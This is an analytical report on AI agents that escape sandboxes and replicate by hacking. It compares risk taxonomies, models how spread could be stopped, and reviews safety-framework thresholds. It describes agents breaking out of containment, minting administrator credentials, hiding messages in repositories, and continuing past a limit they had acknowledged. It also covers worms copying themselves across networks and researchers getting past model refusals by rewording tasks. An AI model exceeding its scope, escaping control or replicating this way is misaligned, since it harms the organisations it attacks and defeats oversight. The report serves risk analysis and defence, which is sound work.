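5. Were they mainly state actors? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

The tree gives a strange result for Case A. If the criminal who assembled the agent counts as its creator, the answer to the second question is no, because the criminal planned to extort only one company. The case then gets the label "bigger than expected", the same as a lab leak, and never reaches the question about intent to harm. The cases involving the tester and the state agency get that label too. If the creator is instead the company that trained the model, and it expected both a major impact and substantial risks, all three cases get the label "wilful indifference".

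Critch and Russell designed the tree for harm to a whole society, and infecting 400 machines would probably not qualify. They also warn that a taxonomy can cover every possibility and still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions. Their tree might do that for society-wide disasters, but it does not separate the criminal in Case A from the tester in Case B.

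### The search for a single cause

Slattery and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking separately whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI was deployed. Each question has an "other" option and gets exactly one answer per risk.

That rule is hard to apply to escapes. In both cases, the operator launched the agent and the agent then crossed into other networks, so neither "human" nor "AI" is enough. The "other" option covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two, as well as unclear ones. The researchers used it for 21% of the risks they coded.

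The second question, about intent, is no easier to answer. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the agent and its operator may have expected different things. An agent seeking a ransom might break into a supplier because it expects to find money there, while its criminal operator expects it to attack only the manufacturer.

Even the timing can be unclear. Cases A and B both happen after deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a mix of unreleased and public models. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such interactions. They made it to compare risks described in documents, where a rough answer may be enough, not to investigate incidents.

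Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, use ten categories made for agents. When a sandbox escape could fit several of them, they classify it "by root cause rather than surface behavior". Suppose the tester in Case B gave the agent a list of permitted systems. It could still have left the manufacturer's network for several reasons:

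- It read a file containing hidden instructions that hijacked it, which is indirect prompt injection.
- It entered the wrong address in a command, which is tool misuse.
- It recognised the limit but broke it to get a better result, which is goal misalignment.
- It lost the list when its harness shortened a long record of events to make room for more, which is a memory risk.

The last of these is a real danger for an agent that runs for three days. Li and colleagues report that agents have taken destructive actions after losing a safety instruction this way, with no attacker involved.

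Sorting by root cause gives more useful labels than sorting by appearance, but it requires an investigation first. The 400 copies also might not all have spread for the same reason.

### The labels compared

The table applies each taxonomy to the whole of Case A and Case B, including the spread.

| Taxonomy | Case A: criminal | Case B: authorised tester |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse and accident | Accident, perhaps also structural |
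| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, then misalignment or a mistake | Misalignment or a mistake |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, then a malfunction | Malfunction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, perhaps also rogue AI | Organisational risk, perhaps also rogue AI |
| Critch and Russell | "Bigger than expected" or wilful indifference | "Bigger than expected" or wilful indifference |
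| Slattery and colleagues | Other cause; intent unclear; after deployment | Other cause; intent unclear; after deployment |
| Li and colleagues | Direct misuse, plus the root cause of the spread | The root cause of the spread |

Most of the taxonomies give Case A at least two labels, one for the crime and one for what the agent did next. The two that classify both cases the same way do so because they either leave out the operator's intent or cannot determine it.

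### How the OECD's monitor labelled the real incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which classified the Melbourne gym case as misuse, also has entries on the escapes of 2026. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the attack as an "AI incident" rather than a hazard. The entry's explanation attributes the attack to a malfunction and a failure of control and containment, and classes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure.

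A second entry, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, covers the same attack and the incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Its explanation classifies the harm differently, as harm to property and organisational security. It also says all four companies' models escaped from controlled environments. That fits OpenAI's agents, but Claude had an open internet connection in Anthropic's main incidents, and the Moonshot case is disputed.

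As in the gym case, an AI system wrote both explanations, so the two harm categories are weak evidence of how the organisation itself would classify the attack. The entries list the industries and people affected, the types of harm and the AI system's task, but not the operator's purpose. Someone looking for criminal operators would have to read each description.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases its incident statistics on the monitor's records and harm labels through August. An attack with two entries could count twice in such statistics, under two kinds of harm.

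### Recording four facts

Investigators could instead record the facts behind the labels separately. For an escaped agent, four facts would cover most of what the taxonomies are meant to capture: the operator's purpose, how the agent went beyond its authorised scope, the state of its containment, and whether anyone can still stop it. Fire investigators can similarly record who lit a house fire, how it spread, whether the sprinklers worked and when it went out, without reducing these facts to "arson" or "accident".

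One reason to keep the facts separate is that they can vary independently. An agent can exceed its scope and still be easy to stop, as happened at UK AISI. If "loss of control" is the only label, it must either cover both disobedience and an inability to stop the agent or leave one out.

The facts also emerge at different times. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not know who had launched the agents or why. A database that required one label that day might well have listed the break-in as misuse, which would have looked wrong once OpenAI came forward. With separate entries, Hugging Face could have written "unknown" for the purpose and updated it later.

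Shah and colleagues give some support to this approach. They say their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. Their example is a misaligned AI that gets a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which combines misalignment and misuse. They expect that using protective measures from each area involved will be productive in such cases, but they also want research into measures designed for combinations.

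Those measures can work against each other, which is another reason to record both parts of a case. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper is about future AI agents of general intelligence, but Case A shows the same problem on a small scale. A model that followed its operator's instructions more faithfully might have stayed out of the other 60 organisations, but it might also have robbed the manufacturer more efficiently. Someone who had recorded only the misalignment could easily miss that second risk. The paper suggests that reducing the danger of misuse requires robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and especially good governance.

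### Why institutions want one answer

The main objection is that officials may need a label to decide whether money comes from the budget for crime prevention or for safety research, whether a law applies, and who leads the response. If they receive only four facts, they may have to choose a label themselves, with less guidance than before.

Each institution can act on the fact that matters to its own decision, without settling whether misuse is the one correct label for the event. The police need to know the operator's purpose. A developer deciding whether to retrain its model needs to know how the agent departed from its scope, and an auditor of test environments needs to know about the containment. An incident team first needs to know whether the agent is still running, and can start work before anyone knows the operator's purpose. Developers already set thresholds by what a model can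 do, and reporting laws define incidents in their own terms.

Using more than one label is less helpful for deciding what to fund. A funder with one grant cannot divide it among the four facts recorded about a case, so it has to decide which weakness would be most valuable to fix. Records of how often each kind of failure occurs can inform that decision but don't settle it.

Each institution might also deal only with its own part of the case, so that nobody looks at the whole. A court could convict the criminal in Case A while the developer left the question of scope unanswered. A blank entry would show the omission to anyone who checked, whereas a single label of "misuse" could hide it.

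The four facts can also be hard to establish. An agent's authorised scope depends on what its operator intended, and a criminal operator has reason to lie about that. Investigators would need to note each entry's source and how sure they were of it.

### A record for Case A

Suppose the criminal told the agent to stay inside the manufacturer's network, and investigators later recover the prompt and some of the agent's written reasoning. Their record might look like this:

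- **Operator's purpose:** to extort the manufacturer. The prompt names no other target and tells the agent to avoid any.
- **Departure from scope:** the agent followed a supplier's remote connection out of the manufacturer's network. It wrote that the supplier was off limits, then continued.
- **Containment:** only the instruction in the prompt. The criminal ran the agent on the open internet and let the harness approve every command.
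- **Ability to stop it:** on the third day, nobody could stop all 400 copies. A month later, the 60 organisations had cleaned every machine.

The first entry supports calling the attack on the manufacturer misuse. Whether the attacks on the other 60 victims also count as misuse depends on whether the term includes harm that the criminal could foresee but did not want. The second entry is misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense, assuming the developer did not want its model used for break-ins. The third would make it hard for the criminal to claim that the harm was just bad luck. The fourth should include dates, because the event could count as a loss of control on the third day but not a month later.

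If the operator had been the authorised tester, the first entry would change, but the technical facts in the other three could stay the same. The second entry might need more than one answer in either case. For example, if reasoning recovered from another machine showed that a copy had mistaken a supplier's server for the manufacturer's, investigators would have to record a deliberate departure for one copy and a mistake for the other.

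## Whether a spreading agent can still be stopped

On the third day of Case A, nobody could stop all 400 copies of the criminal's agent, assuming the copies shared nothing that one person could switch off, such as an account with a company hosting their model.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The operator can shut the agent down, and the company that hosts its model can withdraw access. Defenders can revoke the credentials the agent has stolen, isolate the machines it has entered and patch the flaws it uses. The table compares how well these measures work against each kind of copy.

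| Measure | Copy that calls a hosted model | Copy that carries its own model | Copy that uses a model on another captured machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's off switch | Works if the copy still takes commands from the operator | Same | Same |
| Withdrawing model access | Stops every copy on the account | No effect | No effect |
| Revoking stolen credentials | Closes routes to new machines, but the copy keeps running | Same | Same |
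| Isolating the machine | Stops the copy | Traps the copy, which keeps running | Stops the copy |
| Patching | Protects machines the agent has not yet entered | Same | Same |

Shutting down the original agent leaves its copies running unless the operator built in a way to reach them. The tester in Case B might have built one in and would want to use it, but the criminal in Case A might not have done so, or might be in hiding.

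According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would instead create an off switch at the developer, which the US Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to use. That would help against copies of an agent that call a hosted model, but not against copies running on weights that people have already downloaded.

Blocking an account may not stop a worm permanently either. Guan and colleagues kept hosted models out of their experiment to show that a worm could work without them, but they point out that a future worm could also collect access keys for such models from the machines it captures. The companies hosting the models would then have to find and revoke each stolen key.

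Isolating one machine with a GPU can disable several copies of a worm at once, because copies on weaker machines may depend on the model running there. But in one experiment, the copies could fall back on models that the worm had set up earlier on other machines.

Each patch takes away one of the worm's opportunities to spread, and Guan and colleagues recommend faster patching. The title of Page's Live Science report on the worm, *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), is true in the sense that no single patch is enough, because the worm can look for another flaw.

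### The worm on 33 machines

In an average week-long run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level access on 23.1 of the 33 hosts and started working copies on 20.4. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies, and the average was 5.1.

The worm did this although only 44% of its attempts to break into a machine and gain full access succeeded. A machine that resisted one copy faced others later, each trying a slightly different approach, so a defence that worked most of the time could still eventually fail. The worm also used published advisories to exploit flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after its model's training data ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines with these flaws.

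Guan and colleagues conclude that no single point of control could halt the worm. Their main experiment only partly supports this. They had too few GPUs to give each simulated network its own, so in all 15 runs the worm's copies used a model running on a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. Switching off that pool would have stopped every copy. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. This suggests that it could spread without the pool, but might do so more slowly.

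The network was also easy to attack. Every host had at least one planted flaw, and every host could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. There was no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring of individual machines. The experiment therefore shows what the worm could do with vulnerable machines once it found them, but gives little evidence of how it would fare in a company where most machines were well defended.

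Other choices also limited the worm. It ran on a small model from 2025 and didn't try to hide, so it left regular patterns that a defender could look for. A criminal could tell a similar worm to clean up logs and imitate normal traffic. This worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. That gives defenders more time to respond than older worms did, although faster hardware and better models will shorten that time.

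### Copies that carry their own model

Air and colleagues counted a replication run as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it then attacked anything. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead.

| Attacking model | Runs refused | Runs attempted | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
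| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowers some models' rates considerably, with GPT-5.4's dropping from 33% to 15%. But refusals can't be relied on to stop a spreading agent, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could often avoid refusals by rewording the task.

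Claude Opus went from 6% with Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All the models in the table are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Several models broke into machines more often than they succeeded in copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B got full control of the target in 64% of the runs it attempted, but left a working copy in only 19%. When the researchers set its copies to attack further machines with different flaws, the success rate fell to 9% on the second machine in a chain and 6% on the third. The researchers started these later attacks from saved snapshots of successful copies, so the rates do not include the chance of getting that far.

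Qwen3.6-27B completed the whole chain across three continents without snapshots. It took control of three new machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment. By comparison, the security company Mandiant found in 2024 that organisations typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion.

### The arithmetic of spread

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new copies of the agent each copy creates. If each copy attacks 10 machines and succeeds on 15% of them, it creates 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 new copies on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease the reproduction number, or R.

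One original copy leads to 1.5 copies in the first generation, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth (1.5 to the tenth power). All the generations together come to about 171 copies. The total would reach the 400 machines in Case A after a little over 12 generations, so the agent would need a new generation about every six hours to do it in three days.

The spread dies out if R falls below 1, which with 10 targets per copy means a success rate below 10%. It would not stop at once, though. If defenders cut the success rate to 8% when 400 new copies had yet to attack anything, those copies would take over an average of 320 more machines, the copies on those machines would take over 256, and so on. On average, the agent would take over another 1,600 machines in total before it died out.

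Defenders can also lower R by finding copies sooner. If the success rate stays at 15% but defenders shut down each copy after six attempts instead of ten, each copy produces only 0.9 new ones on average. Fast detection can therefore reduce R as patching does, and being moderately good at both may be enough to stop the spread.

Some success rates in Air and colleagues' experiments were above the 10% threshold and others were below it. If each copy tried 10 targets, copies with the 9% success rate that Qwen3.5-122B had on the second machine would die out, while copies as good as Claude Opus 4.6 would leave about eight successors each. These figures can't serve as estimates of R on the real internet because the targets were too easy, but they show how much the choice of model could matter.

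The simple model leaves out several other things:

- **Chance:** R is an average. Even at 1.5, about 37% of outbreaks that start with a single copy would die out through bad luck, mostly in the first few generations.
- **Limited targets:** copies run out of vulnerable machines and attack the same ones as each other. In the worm experiment, growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas a constant R above 1 would have made it accelerate.
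- **Repeated attempts:** a machine that resists one attack may give way to the fifth, and a password from one machine may open another.
- **Time:** a generation that takes an hour is much harder to deal with than one that takes a week, even if R is the same.

Whether an agent keeps spreading also depends on the mix of machines it can reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of host. An infection confined to either kind would die out, but spread between the two raises the overall growth factor to 1.092, just enough for the infection to sustain itself. External isolation and controls on what can persist on a host bring the factor down to 0.381. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem could easily arise in practice. If each copy produced 0.6 new copies on machines of its own kind and 0.5 on the other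 kind, it would produce 1.1 in total, but a company that tested its laptops and servers separately might think both were safe.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents

No real case has tested these calculations, because none of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have spread by copying itself. But the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to stop a large group of agents, even when they all run on one company's hardware.

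Hugging Face stopped the agents in its own systems without knowing who was running them. Its security team cut their network access on 13 July, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company also closed the flaws the agents had used to get in. These measures may not be the only reason the agents stopped. METR found that many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and the attack was winding down.

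The agents' host took longer. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test, running on a different unreleased model, found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials would not have kept them out, because they could make more.

By then OpenAI had received the alert that led it to discover its part in the attack. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version, which was getting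 little use, on its own systems.

OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any point during the attack, but it did not know that it needed to. People at UK AISI could also have stopped the agents there but, like OpenAI, did not know for a time what the agents were doing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers a more serious possibility, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were willing to share. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

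Sourbut (2026) wrote *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* after the summer's incidents and still treats full escape as hypothetical. In Sourbut's terms, AI agents have so far broken out of their containment and broken into other people's systems.

### How long control has to be lost

Under the loosest definitions, a few minutes would be enough to count as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by researchers at Apollo Research, points out that the European Union's wording could already cover an AI system that cheats on a test, because its user cannot reliably direct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. By that definition, people have long been able to lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

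*Signals in the Noise* says that older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a single threshold. In that view, a sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or escaped it and became an existential risk. Such a definition doesn't cover an outbreak that ends after a month.

The Apollo researchers propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, adapting a US government threshold for events of national importance.

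On this scale Case A is probably a deviation. The 60 organisations would have to lose more than $23 million each, on average, for it to rank higher. NotPetya, a worm that spread in 2017 without AI, caused over $10 billion in damage and would easily have ranked higher.

The scale is less useful for deciding how long a loss must last. The researchers define persistence, as distinct from severity, as the difficulty of stopping both the AI system and the harm it has set in motion. But they had too little information to measure persistence separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. An outbreak that did little economic damage would therefore score low on persistence, even if nobody could ever completely eliminate it.

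Loss of control is better measured from when people try to stop the agent than from when it first exceeds its scope. If nobody has tried, a long attack may only show that nobody was watching, as at OpenAI. If people have tried the measures available to them and the agent is still spreading, they have lost control of it, even if they regain it later. In Case A, that loss could have lasted most of the month if the copies carried their own models, or the few hours the company needed to find the right account if they depended on a hosted model.

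The reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy of the agent makes, is a rough guide to whether defenders are regaining control. They are losing ground if it stays above one despite their efforts, and regaining control once it falls below one, although hundreds of machines may still need cleaning. This test applies only to harm that comes from spreading. An agent that had stopped copying itself but was still destroying data on 400 machines would be just as much out of control.

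Resistance matters as well as duration. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* argues that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. If the copies in Case A hid from defenders and returned to machines that had been cleaned, a month of failed attempts to stop them would be much more worrying than a month spent waiting for 60 IT departments to act.

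Governments might consider far more drastic measures against a globally distributed AI that posed a catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. If those were the only options left, the event would meet even the strictest definitions of loss of control. The 60 organisations in Case A could clean their machines without any of these measures.

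## Cyber and autonomous-replication thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

The agent in Case A could spread because its model was good enough at hacking to break into one machine after another. Several developers have committed to checking for such abilities before they release a model. They explain how in frontier safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

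### How a framework works

A framework starts with a category of risk, such as cyberattack. The developer sets a capability threshold within that category, chooses tests to show whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it has.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no clear precedent.

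OpenAI runs automated tests first and can add expert assessments if it needs more evidence. Its testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best harness available, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later build a better harness. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders.

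The thresholds concern what a model could do, so the damage in one incident does not determine whether its model has crossed one. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The 60 organisations in Case A would have to lose more than $3 billion each to reach that figure. The agent's model might still be over a threshold, because another operator could use it to attack hospitals or power stations.

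### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given "only a high level desired goal".

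A model could reach High either by helping a human attacker or by running attacks itself, while Critical depends on what it can do without help. The thresholds don't depend on the operator's motives, so the agents in Cases A and B would get the same rating if they used the same model.

For a model at the High threshold, OpenAI requires protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

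OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model that was good at hacking, and could work alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring, "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

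The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Under expert supervision, it also wrote an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web file.

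It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule on halting. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. OpenAI can argue that it had put the new safeguards in place by then. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced the rewrite only on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 wording.

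### Whether tests inside the company count

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a framework that applied only to products would not have covered that model.

The 2025 framework covers major agents that OpenAI deploys only to its own staff, if they are much more capable than earlier systems. The Critical threshold also applies during development. At High, however, safeguards against misalignment are required only for "large-scale internal deployment". A cyber test with tens of thousands of agents is large, but it is debatable whether it counts as deployment.

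OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on internal deployments and its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored all work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all tool use.

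These rules depend on the model's ability and its access to tools, so they would cover a test like the one in July whether or not anyone called it a deployment. OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external release.

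### How replication lost its place

OpenAI used to track a risk category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 it split the category into three and kept tracking only AI self-improvement. The other two, long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI said its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough for replication to be a tracked risk. Tracked risks must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and their harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If replication met these criteria, OpenAI would track it again.

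OpenAI's research category for replication covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". But it applies only if the model does all this without using abilities from the tracked categories. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers uses a tracked ability, so OpenAI would deal with it under cybersecurity. The replication category would then cover only agents that spread by other means, such as by renting servers with stolen money.

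Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, has more practical effect. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against both misalignment and misuse.

Anthropic made a similar change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. Version 2.0, from 2024, downgraded replication to a "checkpoint", which did not in itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, drops it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 2.0 had no formal threshold for cyberattack either, but listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating.

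The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left it out. The third version, from September 2025, has a threshold for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks and an exploratory one for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

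All three companies once counted replication among their triggers, and all three dropped it while models were getting better at replicating. They moved much of the danger into other categories, such as hacking and misalignment, so although the change looks bad, it does not necessarily mean they stopped caring about the danger.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

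The cyber offence category mainly covers models that enable large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious people to carry out. The loss of control category covers people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the code lists self-replication among its possible sources. A self-propagating hacking agent could therefore fall into two of the code's four categories.

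Under the code, each developer defines its own risk levels and explains why they are suitable. The code does not set a level of hacking or self-replication ability at which safeguards become compulsory. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how its practices match the code and a California law (OpenAI, 2026). It covers loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not track as a category, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

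Loss of control is also hard to turn into a test. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a series of office tasks that began harmlessly and later included a risky request. They counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state. Agents failed 44.4% of the time overall and 93.3% of the time in scenarios the researchers had linked to the code's loss-of-control category.

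Those agents could only list, read and write files in a sandbox with no network connection. A model could do very badly on this test and still be unable to break into a computer. The result is useful evidence about whether users can lead an agent step by step into unsafe changes, but a developer worried about Case A would need a different test.

### The same agent under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its model can power an agent like the one in Case A, which breaks into machines without help and runs working copies of itself on them. The table shows how the versions of the rules described above would apply.

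| Framework | Category | Help to a person, or the model alone? | Safeguards that follow | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Cybersecurity | Either at High; the model alone at Critical | High: against theft, misuse and misalignment. Critical: halt development until safeguards are ready | High: large-scale internal deployment. Critical: all development |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | No replication threshold in 3.0; cyber operations only under investigation in 2.0 | The 2.0 replication checkpoint concerned the model alone | The checkpoint did not in itself require ASL-3 | Replication does not trigger ASL-3 protections inside the company either |
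| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Cyber uplift, and perhaps misalignment | Help to a person for cyber; the model alone for misalignment | Stronger security for the weights and a safety review before release | Reviews extend to large internal deployments for AI research thresholds, not for cyber |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence and loss of control | Mostly help to a person for cyber; the model alone for loss of control | The developer sets risk levels and has to justify its safeguards | Covers development of models bound for the EU market; less clear for models kept for research |

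OpenAI's rules fit this agent best because they cover both a hostile user and a model that misbehaves unprompted. They still might not apply if the agent could only break into poorly protected machines, because one route to High requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The hosts that Guan and colleagues' worm took over, for example, hardly met that description. The other route, automating the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, might cover such a model, but its wording is open to interpretation.

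None of the company frameworks would help much in Case C if the state agency had trained its own model, because they bind only the companies that wrote them.

### Hacking without copying

An agent that calls a hosted model can spread to hundreds of machines without moving the model's weights. It would fail a developer's replication test that requires the model to transfer its weights.

The replication tests that Air and colleagues ran show how much the definition of self-replication matters. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but it was installing a Qwen model. By a strict definition, Claude therefore replicated itself 0% of the time, although the 81% figure would matter much more to someone dealing with an outbreak.

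The Qwen models could copy their own weights, but hacking the target was often easier. Qwen3.6-35B took full control of the target in 81% of its runs and left a working copy in 13%. An older version of the same size took control in 36% and never left a working copy. Runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at the handover to a second agent, which was meant to do the copying but often couldn't find the model's files.

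These were all easy targets. The strongest hacking results of 2026 come from much harder tests, and those did not measure copying at all.

On 1 December, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

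AISI said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It had switched off their safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions this as a general limit of its ranges, which also lack defensive software and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The models can evidently defeat strong defences that nobody is monitoring, but an alert security team might still stop them.

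Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, "Elite".

None of these results would show whether Astra could keep an outbreak going, which would require it to set up copies that kept working, found new targets and survived as defenders removed earlier ones.

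### Copying without hacking

Some models can copy themselves to another machine if they are given access to it. Air and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025. In one, by Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts. It had direct access to the target machine, so it did not need to hack anything. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, over half the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines.

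*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats cyber offence and self-replication as separate risks. Each has a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark intolerable danger. In the laboratory's tests, no model crossed a red line. A few reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication, but no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

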